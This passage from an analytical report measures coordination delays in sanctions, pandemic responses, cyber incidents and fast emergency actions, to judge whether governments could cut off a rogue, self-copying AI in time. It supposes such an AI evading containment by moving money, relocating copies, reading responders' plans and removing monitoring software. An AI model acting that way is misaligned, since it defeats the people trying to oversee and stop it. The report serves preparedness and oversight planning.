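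After governments agree on sanctions, the wait for them to take full effect can be much longer than the talks. Under the EU embargo on Russian oil, buyers could carry out existing contracts for six months after the embargo began for crude oil and eight months for refined products. The Commission had already proposed the six months for crude, so the negotiations didn't cause that delay. The deadline for refined products moved from the end of 2022 in the proposal to 5 February 2023 in the final regulation. These periods were meant to phase out the oil "in an orderly fashion", according to the European Commission's *EU adopts sixth package of sanctions against Russia* (2022).

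The embargo on Iraq had no such period, so governments can leave it out. In a cut-off they would have a strong reason to do so, because notice to the operators might also reach the AI. But they might still want to give a few hours' warning if a hospital's records were in the same building.

Countries also need time to put agreed sanctions into effect. An EU regulation applies directly in all member states, whereas most UN sanctions depend on each country to carry them out under its own laws. In 2006 Argentina's ambassador voted for resolution 1718 and said in the same meeting that his country did not intend to pass laws on certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Almost ten years later, a UN panel said member states' "low level of implementation" had helped North Korea's weapons programmes, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions*.

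Even a working system has small delays. Banks check their customers against lists of sanctioned names, which they need as data. OpenSanctions' *EU sanctions data* (2024) explains that a separate department of the Commission watches the Official Journal for new names and updates the database. This usually takes a day or two, and longer for a big package. A rogue AI with a bank account could move its money during that time.

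### Would a cut-off be faster or slower?

Sanctions may well exaggerate how long governments would take to agree on cutting off a rogue AI. Governments intend sanctions to hurt for months and to leave the target time to bargain. After the vote in 2006, several Council members stressed that they would lift the measures if North Korea complied. A month of talks delayed the oil embargo but didn't make it impossible, so no government had to choose between insisting on its exemption and having an embargo at all. If an AI were spreading by the hour, governments might accept a rougher text. In some other fields, joint action has taken only hours or days.

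On the other hand, the governments knew almost immediately what had happened and who was responsible, because Iraq's army was in Kuwait and North Korea announced its own test. Nobody had to convince sceptical ministers with evidence from server logs. The governments also had permanent ambassadors in one building, standing procedures and, in most of these cases, earlier sanctions to copy. A group of countries and cloud companies trying to shut down an AI might first have to agree on who belongs in the group.

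In the first of the previous section's two invented examples, the 30-day case, responders had 20 days for talks. If they talked for five days and gave 11 days of notice, as with SWIFT, the whole response would take 24 days and the cut-off would work. In the ten-day case, they had half a day for talks. Every agreement in the table took longer than that, even those that followed months of preparation.

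All seven measures in the table were eventually agreed, which makes governments look quicker than they are. If a threatened veto stops anyone from drafting a resolution, there is no adoption date to count to. A larger sample that includes failures would give a fairer picture. EUSANCT, a University of Konstanz dataset, comes close. It covers sanctions that the EU, the United States and the UN threatened or imposed from 1989 to 2015, according to the university's *EUSANCT* page, and its case-based version lists 325 cases, according to *The effectiveness of sanctions*. The researchers present it as a tool for studying when sanctions begin, what side effects they have and whether they work. Their main finding is that the imposition and effectiveness of sanctions vary widely between the three senders, not how long agreement usually takes. Someone could perhaps use the same cases to measure the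 time from threat to adoption and count how often threatened sanctions were never adopted.

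## How long have governments taken to act together in pandemics?

Pandemics are a closer match than sanctions for an AI that copies itself, because a virus keeps spreading while governments talk, whereas the target of sanctions stays much the same.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international emergency under a treaty called the International Health Regulations. For COVID-19, a committee of 15 independent experts advised WHO's director-general, who made the decision (UN News, 2020). A declaration warns and advises governments, but each government decides for itself whether to close schools or restrict travel. So we don't count a declaration as agreement in the sense we used for sanctions.

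### COVID-19

Wuhan's health commission reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. According to a WHO timeline (2020), China shared the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China a day later, and a WHO mission said on 22 January that there was evidence that the virus was spreading between people in Wuhan.

The emergency committee met that day and the next, but its members couldn't reach a consensus on the evidence they had and asked to meet again within ten days. On 30 January they agreed, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. WHO knew of 7,818 cases by then, 82 of them outside China. It first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the regulations then had no level above the emergency it had already declared.

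Many governments took much longer to act than the committee did. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* dates the first firm measures to 13 March in the United States, which declared a national emergency, and to 20 March in the United Kingdom, which began closing schools. Those dates are 43 and 50 days after WHO's declaration.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, co-chaired by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, later concluded that WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January, and it blamed formal procedures for the slow start (Common Dreams, 2021). It was harsher about the weeks that followed. The need for a full-scale response was clear by the end of January, yet too many countries waited to see what would happen, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.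 It praised China and some countries in Asia and the Pacific for acting early.

In April 2020 Tedros defended WHO's timing, saying it had sounded the alarm early. When it did so, on 30 January, there had been no deaths outside China. By the time he spoke, the number of cases worldwide was approaching three million, more than 350 times the January figure.

Only a small part of this delay looks like coordination delay. The committee members wanted more evidence and agreed once they had it, so the eight days from 22 to 30 January count toward C. Most of the following six weeks probably don't, because a government can close its own schools without anyone else's consent, and those that held off in February were mostly unconvinced or unwilling to accept the consequences. If every government had been willing, as the test for delay alone assumes, many could have acted in the first week of February.

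### Ebola, in 2014 and in 2026

The response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was slow at every stage. The first patient fell ill in December 2013 and the outbreak was public by March 2014, according to the Associated Press report *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (ABC News, 2026). WHO didn't declare an international emergency until August, when roughly 1,000 people had died, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

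In 2026 WHO moved much faster. On 5 May it received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. On 15 May a laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine, according to WHO (2026). Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, 12 days after the alert. He told reporters he was the first director-general to do so before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). He had first consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

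But the virus had already been spreading for a long time. The earliest patient known in May had fallen ill on 24 April, which suggested a gap of three weeks. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa said that genetic sequencing indicated the outbreak began in February, and that health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid. Responders to a rogue AI could easily make the same error about D, since they would count from the first trace they found.

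Identifying the virus also went badly. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) explains that the usual rapid test in Congo detects the common Zaire species of Ebola but misses the Bundibugyo species. The first samples came back negative, which made the outbreak look less like Ebola. Two samples taken on 3 and 7 May did not reach the national laboratory in Kinshasa until 14 May, and they arrived poorly refrigerated and in small quantities. Software that recognises only known malware could similarly find nothing wrong on a machine running a rogue AI.

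| Outbreak | First case or report to recognition | Recognition to declared emergency | After the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | About 3 months | About 5 months | More than 11,000 deaths by the end |
| COVID-19 | At least 22 days | 8 days | 43 days to firm US measures, 50 to British ones |
| Ebola, Congo, 2026 | 11 to 15 weeks | 2 days | Still spreading after six months |

The table dates the recognition of COVID-19 to 22 January, when WHO had evidence of spread between people. Counting from the genetic sequence would give a C of 18 days instead of 8.

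Ebola kept spreading for months after the quick declaration in 2026. Congo and Uganda had 134 confirmed cases on 29 May (WHO, 2026), and Congo alone had 5,794 by 26 August (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Confirmed cases therefore doubled roughly every 16 days, although some of the increase may reflect better testing. They then took three months to double again. By 26 November Congo had more than 12,000 confirmed cases and 5,904 deaths, and only 15% of new cases were among contacts health workers already knew about (The Straits Times, *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*).

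Most of the obstacles were in carrying out the response. Responders worked amid a rebel conflict, with too little protective gear, and some health workers went on strike because nobody had paid them. But the head of the African Union's health agency, Jean Kaseya, also called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). So governments don't always finish agreeing before they start to act. They may agree in two days that something is an emergency and still be arguing six months later about who pays for what.

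The hypothetical ten-day case leaves half a day for agreement, so even two days would be too long. Tedros also had to consult only two ministers.

### What a few days cost

Researchers have estimated the cost of delay by fitting a model to a real epidemic and then running it again with the restrictions on a different date. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* did this for Germany. In the first phase, each infected person infected about 0.41 others per day, and about 12% of infected people recovered per day. Infections therefore grew at a rate of

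0.41 − 0.12 = 0.29 per day

which means they doubled about every 2.4 days. Five days at that rate multiply infections by e^(0.29 × 5), or about 4.3. In the simulations, moving strict restrictions five days in either direction from 16 March changed the total number of cases at least threefold, according to a review of such models, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*.

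The review also covers a model of China's epidemic. In the model, China would have had 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures had begun five days earlier, and 351,874 if they had begun five days later, so a ten-day difference made the epidemic almost nine times as large. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modeled American counties and found that taking the measures of spring 2020 one or two weeks earlier would have prevented a substantial number of deaths.

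*To Procrastinate or Not to Procrastinate* gives governments two weeks to observe an outbreak, then models delays of one to four weeks beyond that. These delays made a large difference in all four countries it modelled, under both strong and moderate measures.

These results depend on the generous assumption that the same measures would have worked equally well at the earlier date. People who stayed at home in late March had seen news reports of hospitals filling up, and they might have ignored the same order two weeks before. Some would also have stayed at home without any order, in which case the models overstate the effect of the government's measures.

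Comparisons between real places give less dramatic results than the simulations. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order changed the time until cases and deaths peaked by only about one day. The effect was stronger in regions that acted late, so there may be a date after which an order does much less good. This doesn't really contradict the simulations, because one epidemic can be several times as large as another even if both peak on almost the same day. But it is a reason to treat the simulations' exact multiples with caution.

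Measures also need time to work after they begin. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Public Health Intervention Strategies for Mitigating COVID-19 Pandemic* estimated how American states' measures changed the reproduction number, the number of people each infected person infects. Lockdowns reduced it by about 0.6 within five days, while stay-at-home orders made no measurable difference in that time.

When a virus doubles every 2.4 days, a day's delay in raising the alarm is as harmful as a day's delay in committee. At that rate, infections would have grown roughly tenfold during the committee's eight-day delay in January 2020. The members waited because they wanted better evidence, which can be the best choice for a slow disease. But according to *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, when an epidemic grows as quickly as early COVID-19 did, there is effectively no time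 to learn about it before a decision is needed. If an AI were copying itself at a similar pace, governments would likewise have to act on evidence they would normally consider insufficient.

### What governments changed afterwards

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, adding a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alarm. Tedros, WHO's director-general, considered using the new level for the Ebola outbreak in May 2026 but decided that the outbreak did not meet the criteria. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the pandemic agreement, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that the United States rejected the amendments and says it left WHO in January 2026.

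Having a higher level of alarm doesn't make anyone raise the alarm sooner. The one clear time saving in 2026 came from Tedros declaring the emergency before he asked the committee, which gained two days over waiting for its meeting on 19 May. He could do this because the decision was his and he needed to consult only the two countries concerned. The equivalent for an AI cut-off would be to let one person start the response while the others were still joining the call.

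The larger reform is the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025. They left one annex for later. It is meant to set up a system in which countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. Countries can't ratify the treaty until they agree on the annex, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reports.

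World Health Organization (WHO) members missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced agreement on it, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and three more are due early in 2027. The members now aim to have the annex ready for their assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reported that some delegations said after the September round that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus disagrees, and told delegates in November that the real deadline was the next pandemic.

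If the annex works, laboratories would get samples sooner and could develop tests and vaccines sooner, which would shorten attribution and execution. It would help much less with C. The treaty mostly creates duties to share, such as a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. It gives WHO no power to order a lockdown, so a government that waited through February 2020 could legally delay again in the next pandemic.

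### How far the comparison carries

A government that acts alone in a pandemic still protects some of its own people, so it has a reason to start before the others. A government that shuts down the only copy of a rogue AI on its territory may gain almost nothing if copies abroad can replace it. Governments facing a rogue AI would therefore depend on one another more than they did in March 2020, and C would matter more.

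A rogue AI would, however, have fewer possible hosts than a virus, which would make it easier to contain. Almost anybody can catch a new virus, whereas only some machines can run a large AI model, and their owners are easier to list than eight billion people. Shutting down a machine is also much easier than confining a person, who still needs food. Most of this advantage would disappear if the AI ran equally well on home computers.

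Health officials can shrink an outbreak without finding every patient at once, as long as each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. By the same logic, the number of copies of an AI would fall if responders shut them down faster than the remaining copies could start new ones. It is harder to confirm that none are left. By mid-November 2026, Kenya had recorded nine Ebola cases and Nigeria one, as The Rio Times reports. Both countries can declare their outbreaks over after 42 days without a new case, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That is twice the virus's longest incubation period. An AI has no equivalent time limit, because somebody could restart a copy stored on a disk years later.

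A virus also doesn't plan. WHO's committee could announce that it would meet again within ten days without affecting how the virus spread. An AI that learned of such a meeting might use the ten days to move its copies to other computers.

*Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a British modelling study, points out that restrictions which start everywhere on the same day can come too early in some places and too late in others, so it also tested restrictions that began county by county. But if a rogue AI can react, a staggered cut-off would warn the copies still running. The parties would have to agree on the hour as well as the measure, and keep the plan secret until then.

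## How long does it take to coordinate a response to a cyber incident?

Cyber incidents resemble an escaped AI more closely than epidemics do, because the problem is spread across computers that many organizations own. In the cases below, people or faulty software caused the damage, not an AI acting on its own.

Four dates matter in each case: when the intrusion or fault began, when somebody discovered it, when other organizations received a warning, and when they had repaired their machines. D lies between the first two. A and C both fall between discovery and warning, and the records often don't separate them.

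### Two years undetected, then an order overnight

In 2022, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps large organizations monitor their networks. Intruders got into the company's network as early as January 2019. From February 2020 they hid malicious code in a file that went out with Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The code stayed inactive on each customer's machine for about two weeks before gathering information. A security company found the first evidence in November 2020, so D was about 22 months from the break-in, or seven to eight months from the first tainted update.

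The order to disconnect came quickly once the attack was public. On Sunday 13 December 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued emergency directive *ED 21-01*, which required federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion products immediately. The agencies' chief information officers had until noon on Monday to confirm that this had been done.

CISA's order was very nearly a cut-off, and CISA didn't have to persuade the agencies to join. American law lets it issue such an order when it reasonably suspects a serious threat, and the agencies have to comply. But the order did not cover the military, the intelligence agencies or private companies. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update. The order was also too broad at first, and CISA narrowed the list of affected versions five days later. Starting too broad seems sensible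 in an emergency, since an agency can reconnect a server that turns out to be harmless.

The time people took to act on the discovery itself is harder to determine. The directive came 13 to 42 days after the first evidence, depending on when in November that evidence emerged. Investigators needed some of that time to work out what had happened, so C was probably a good deal shorter.

The federal government announced a group to coordinate its response on 16 December, three days after the order. The order also came first in March 2021, when Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email servers. CISA issued an order on 3 March, and the coordinating group first met on 16 March. The orders could precede coordination because each agency that disconnected a server made itself safer, whatever the others did.

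The US government named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the culprit on 15 April 2021, 123 days after the directive. Agencies could act before then because they only needed to know which software to unplug. A cloud provider in another country would probably want more evidence before shutting down a customer's machines.

Repair took months. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quote GAO's finding that several agencies still had work to do in June 2021. Six of the 23 civilian agencies GAO asked did not have good enough records to determine what had happened on their networks. GAO warned that the intruders might still have undetected access, even though CISA was fairly confident that they were gone.

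### Everyone was willing, and repair still took years

Log4j is free software that other programs use to record their activity. In 2013, its volunteer developers accepted a new feature that unintentionally let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry, gives an unusually detailed timeline of what followed.

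An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021. The developers added a fix to the code on 5 December but did not announce it. On 9 December the engineer warned them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. On 10 December Apache released the fix, earlier than planned, and CISA urged everyone to install it.

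Attackers were about as fast. One company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

CISA's emergency directive followed on 17 December, eight days after disclosure, and gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. On 22 December, 13 days after disclosure, the American agencies published a joint advisory with their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA had issued its own first statement within a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the joint advisory contained much more technical detail and nobody had to wait for it before installing the fix. Still, its publication date is one of the few in these cases that depended on several governments agreeing.

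Preparing the fix may have revealed the flaw. Apache had decided that it couldn't keep the flaw secret, because too many organizations used Log4j and Apache's developers work in public. The security company behind the WeChat post had analysed the trial version of the fix from 6 December. The Board considered it a reasonable guess that the company found the flaw there, but could not confirm it. People preparing a cut-off would run a similar risk if the AI could read their draft plans.

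Most of the work came after Apache released the fix. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, and many organizations didn't know they used it, because it often came inside another company's product. They had to search their own systems first. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, about a year's work for 16 people. Researchers also found further flaws, and Apache released more fixes on 14, 18 and 28 December, so some teams had to start again several times over the holidays. The Board expects vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

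The Log4j response is a useful comparison because it comes close to a case in which everybody is willing to act. The Board found high levels of cooperation, and security staff worked through weekends. Repair was still slow because people could not find the software. Responders would have the same problem with copies of an AI on rented servers or hijacked office computers, and those copies might also move. The damage was smaller than many experts had expected, though the Board adds that nobody keeps reliable figures on how often attackers used the flaw.

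### When one person or company could stop the spread

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Two months earlier, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw the worm used, but many owners hadn't installed it.

The same day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to track the infections, which didn't require permission from any government or company. Hutchins did not know it at the time, but the worm was programmed to stop if the address answered. New infections fell sharply within hours. Seven months later, the American government publicly blamed North Korea for the attack.

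Hutchins could only stop the worm from spreading. Files it had already encrypted stayed encrypted, and other people soon released versions without a working kill switch. He was also lucky that the worm's creators had left a switch that anyone could activate for a few dollars, and it would be unwise to count on a rogue AI having one.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, had much more control over the problem it caused in July 2024. Its software runs on customers' Windows machines and receives frequent updates. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The company withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. More than eight million devices crashed in those 78 minutes.

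CrowdStrike could withdraw the file without negotiating with anyone, because it had sent the file itself. But many of the crashed machines could not start properly to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with restoring many systems within hours, but the rest took longer. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows sensors (the copies of its program on customers' machines) were online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery.

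The first figure makes the recovery look more complete than it was, because it counts all sensors, including those that never crashed. If one machine in ten had crashed, having 97% of sensors online after five days could mean that almost a third of the crashed machines were still down. Even so, repair took roughly 200 times as long as withdrawing the file.

The outage also shows how fast a single company can stop machines all over the world. A company with the same access to computers running a rogue AI might be able to shut them down in about an hour, but only if its software was already installed on them and the AI had not removed it.

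### How long intruders hide, and how fast they move

Famous cases may give a distorted picture of how long detection takes, since people remember the extreme ones. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in 2025 that across the break-ins it investigated in 2024, intruders had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intrusion itself, 26 when an outsider such as the police told the victim, and 5 when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note.

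If D were 11 days, it would use up the whole window in the earlier hypothetical ten-day case. In the 30-day case, it would cut the time for talks from 20 days to 14.

Intruders can move to other machines long before that. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine in the same network. It reported in 2025 that the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 was 48 minutes, down from 62 the year before, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. To confine an average intruder to one machine, a company would have to notice and react in under an hour, which leaves almost no time to contact another company, let alone a ministry.

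Both companies sell protection against the threats they measure, so they profit from alarming figures. Their customers are not a random sample of victims. The Mandiant median leaves out intrusions not yet discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. Neither company measured AI systems, and moving to a second office computer is far easier than finding a machine that can run a large model.

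### What a reporting deadline guarantees

Governments have tried to speed up warnings by law. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. These organizations must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notice. The authorities should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where they can, and must inform any other EU countries affected.

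The United States has no general rule in force that requires organizations to report cyber incidents. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. They would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

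CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing the CIRCIA incident-reporting rule and sent it to the White House for review a year later. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still there on 10 November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, it is expected to take effect in early 2027, about five years after the act.

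These deadlines guarantee that an authority is notified, but they don't limit D, because the clock starts only when the victim knows or reasonably believes that something has happened. SolarWinds' intruders could have stayed hidden for the same 22 months under either law. A victim that took the full 72 hours to report would use up all the time that the ten-day case allows for attribution, though it could report sooner.

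Notices could still shorten A. If an AI rented servers from one company and hijacked computers at another, the two incidents would look unrelated to the victims. Mascellino writes that CISA hopes better reports will help it connect events that otherwise seem separate. Companies can also share such information when the law doesn't require it. During the Log4j response, members of a group that CISA had set up with industry gave CISA 17 analyses days before publishing them.

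Neither law sets a deadline for a joint decision. An authority in one country may learn of an incident within a day and tell another country, and the two may then spend weeks deciding whether to disconnect anything.

### Which stage took longest

| Incident | Start to discovery | Discovery to warning or order | Repair | Could one party stop the spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About 22 months | 13 to 42 days | Unfinished at several agencies after 6 months | No, the intruders were already inside |
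| Log4j | About 8 years for the flaw | 15 days to disclosure, 23 to the US order | Perhaps a decade or longer | No |
| WannaCry | Hours | Hours | Varied by victim | Largely |
| CrowdStrike update | Under 78 minutes | Withdrawn within the same 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online after 11 days | Yes, for new crashes |

Detection took longest at SolarWinds, and repair took longest after the CrowdStrike update. For Log4j, the slowest stage depends on whether one counts the eight years the flaw went unreported. The Board found no sign that anyone had exploited it before December 2021, and from then on repair was by far the slowest stage. In two of the four cases, one party with access to a central point could stop most of the further damage. In one case that point was the web address the worm checked, and in the other it was the system that distributed the update. Four well-known incidents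 are too few to say how common this is.

Coordination delay was probably not decisive in any of these incidents. The SolarWinds intruders had already spent months inside their victims' networks when the evidence turned up, and agreeing on a response immediately would not have changed that. With Log4j, even if everyone had agreed instantly, they still would not have known where the software was.

But these cases are weak evidence of how long C would be in a cut-off, because hardly anyone had to wait for a joint decision. A company that patched Log4j was safer the same day even if its competitors did nothing, but a cloud provider that shut down one copy of an AI would be no safer if other copies kept running elsewhere. CISA could order a whole group of agencies to unplug their servers overnight, but it has no authority over a cloud provider in Ireland, Brazil or Singapore.

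## When has joint action been fast, and why?

Every agreement on sanctions took at least a day, and most took much longer. But some emergency measures covering a whole country, or several, have taken effect within hours or even seconds. Four cases help explain what makes this speed possible, though they are weak evidence of how often joint action is fast because they were hand-picked.

### Clearing the sky in two and a half hours

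By 9:03 a.m. on 11 September 2001, hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, banned all take-offs, verbally at 9:26 and in writing at 9:29, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2007). A third plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37. Rutgers Law Review's *8.1 FAA Awareness* recounts that the FAA's command centre learned of this from television at 9:42. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The head of the FAA told Congress that the order came at 9:45.

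About 4,500 aircraft were in the air. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account from the US National Archives, reports that all commercial and private flights were down by 12:16, two and a half hours after the order and three and a half hours after the first crash. If responders recognized the attack at 9:03, C was 42 minutes. Sliney gave the order about three minutes after hearing about the Pentagon.

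Nobody had rehearsed the shutdown, and it was Sliney's first day in the job. Dwyre calls it the first unplanned shutdown of American airspace (the planned ones were air-defence exercises in the early 1960s). But controllers land planes all day, so they were doing familiar work on an unusual scale.

One agency closed the airspace, so most of this was not joint action in the sense used here. The exception was that Canada took in more than 200 flights bound for the United States. Many were already over the Atlantic, and some might not have had enough fuel to turn back.

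### Six central banks in four days

At 7:00 a.m. Washington time on 8 October 2008, the central banks of the United States, Canada, Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and the euro area announced interest-rate cuts in a joint statement, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008). Japan's central bank expressed support but did not cut its rate.

According to Lanman's (2008) report for Bloomberg, Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, first raised the idea of a joint rate cut by telephone with his British and European counterparts on the weekend of 4 and 5 October. At 6 a.m. on 7 October, the heads of the Canadian and Japanese central banks joined them on a call to edit a statement that the Federal Reserve had drafted. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee met by video at 5:30 that afternoon and voted unanimously for the cut. The announcement came four days after the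 first calls and 25 hours after the call about the text.

The crisis was already weeks old when the central banks cut rates together. The Federal Reserve had agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the failing insurer AIG on 16 September, 22 days before the cut. On 29 September it expanded its dollar lending arrangements with nine foreign central banks, including all five that later joined the rate cut. The European Central Bank had worried mainly about inflation and didn't signal that it was considering a cut until 2 October. Much of the three weeks therefore went into changing minds about whether to cut, so C is closer to four days than to 22.

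Each bank could act without asking its parliament. A 1998 law makes the Bank of England responsible for setting rates, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Special Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 8 October 2008* (2008). The Bank's governor described the joint plan to the other eight members of the Monetary Policy Committee, and all nine voted to join, as Financial Mirror's *BoE unanimous on Oct coordinated rate cut* reports. The timing was also convenient, because the special meeting took place only hours before the committee's regular meeting was due, according to the Bank of England (2008).

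A former Federal Reserve governor told Lanman that a joint move on interest rates is easier than it looks because central bankers talk to one another all the time. In *Policy Coordination Among Central Banks*, Bernanke (2008) also mentions frequent phone calls, but says that joint decisions on interest rates have been quite rare. He adds that monetary policy had not resolved the strains in financial markets. Agreeing quickly on a measure does not guarantee that it will be enough.

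### Thirty-two governments in a day

The International Energy Agency (IEA) was created in 1974, and its members keep emergency stocks of oil. On 28 February 2026, a war began in the Middle East that impeded shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. The agency's director called an extraordinary meeting for 10 March. The next day, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA. The previous largest release, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, was 182.7 million barrels.

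Agreement came 11 days after the war started, but only one day after the meeting. Governments may have spent the ten days before the meeting waiting to see how long the disruption would last.

The oil moved more slowly. Japan planned to start releasing oil on 16 March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), 16 days after the war began. Releases from Europe and the Americas were not due to begin until the end of the month (News On AIR, *IEA to release emergency oil reserves to stabilise global prices*, 2026).

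The members had done the slowest part of the work long before, by buying and storing the oil. They held more than 1.2 billion barrels, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation. The members had also released oil jointly five times before, in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022 (IEA, 2026). A few governments controlled most of the oil. *IEA nations to release 400mbbl of oil amid Middle East crisis* (Mishra, 2026) reports that President Trump authorised 172 million barrels from the American reserve, 43% of the total.

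### Relays that act in seconds

When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down under the extra load, and the frequency of the grid drops. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid may collapse. To prevent this, engineers install relays that disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls below a set value. In continental Europe, the relays disconnect the first blocks at 49 hertz; the normal frequency is 50. This is called load shedding, and it takes seconds at most.

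Load shedding requires no decision in the moment, because the grid operators agreed on the thresholds beforehand and chose which customers would lose power. The countries of continental Europe share one grid, so each operator sheds its part of the load without calling the others. Of the four cases, load shedding is the closest to an automatic joint cut-off.

On 9 August 2019, Britain lost a large wind farm and a gas plant almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. A little over a minute later, the grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, the British threshold for automatic disconnection, and relays cut off about a million customers. The grid survived, and the customers had their power back within about 45 minutes.

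Automatic action can also fail. On 28 April 2025, relays on the Spanish and Portuguese grids disconnected customers as designed, but both grids still collapsed. The trouble had begun with high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further. Similarly, an automatic cut-off triggered by, say, a sudden jump in network traffic would miss an AI that copied itself slowly.

### Which features made them fast

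| | Airspace | Interest rates | Oil stocks | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger to effect | 3.5 hours | 4 days from the first call, 22 from the AIG rescue | 16 days to Japan's release, about a month in Europe and the Americas | Seconds |
| Authority granted in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rehearsed procedure | No, but routine tasks | Partly | Five earlier releases | Settings chosen beforehand |
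| Who decided | Mainly one official | Six central banks | 32 governments | Nobody at the time |
| Reversible | Yes, over days | Yes | Yes, by buying oil back | Yes, often within an hour |
| Takes effect unless someone objects | No | No | No | No, relays don't wait for objections |
| Automatic execution | No | No | No | Yes |

In all four cases, those who acted had been given the authority in advance, as had the American cyber agency that ordered SolarWinds servers unplugged overnight. Advance authority can't be the whole explanation, though, because EU governments had every legal power to stop buying Russian oil and still took 99 days to adopt the embargo.

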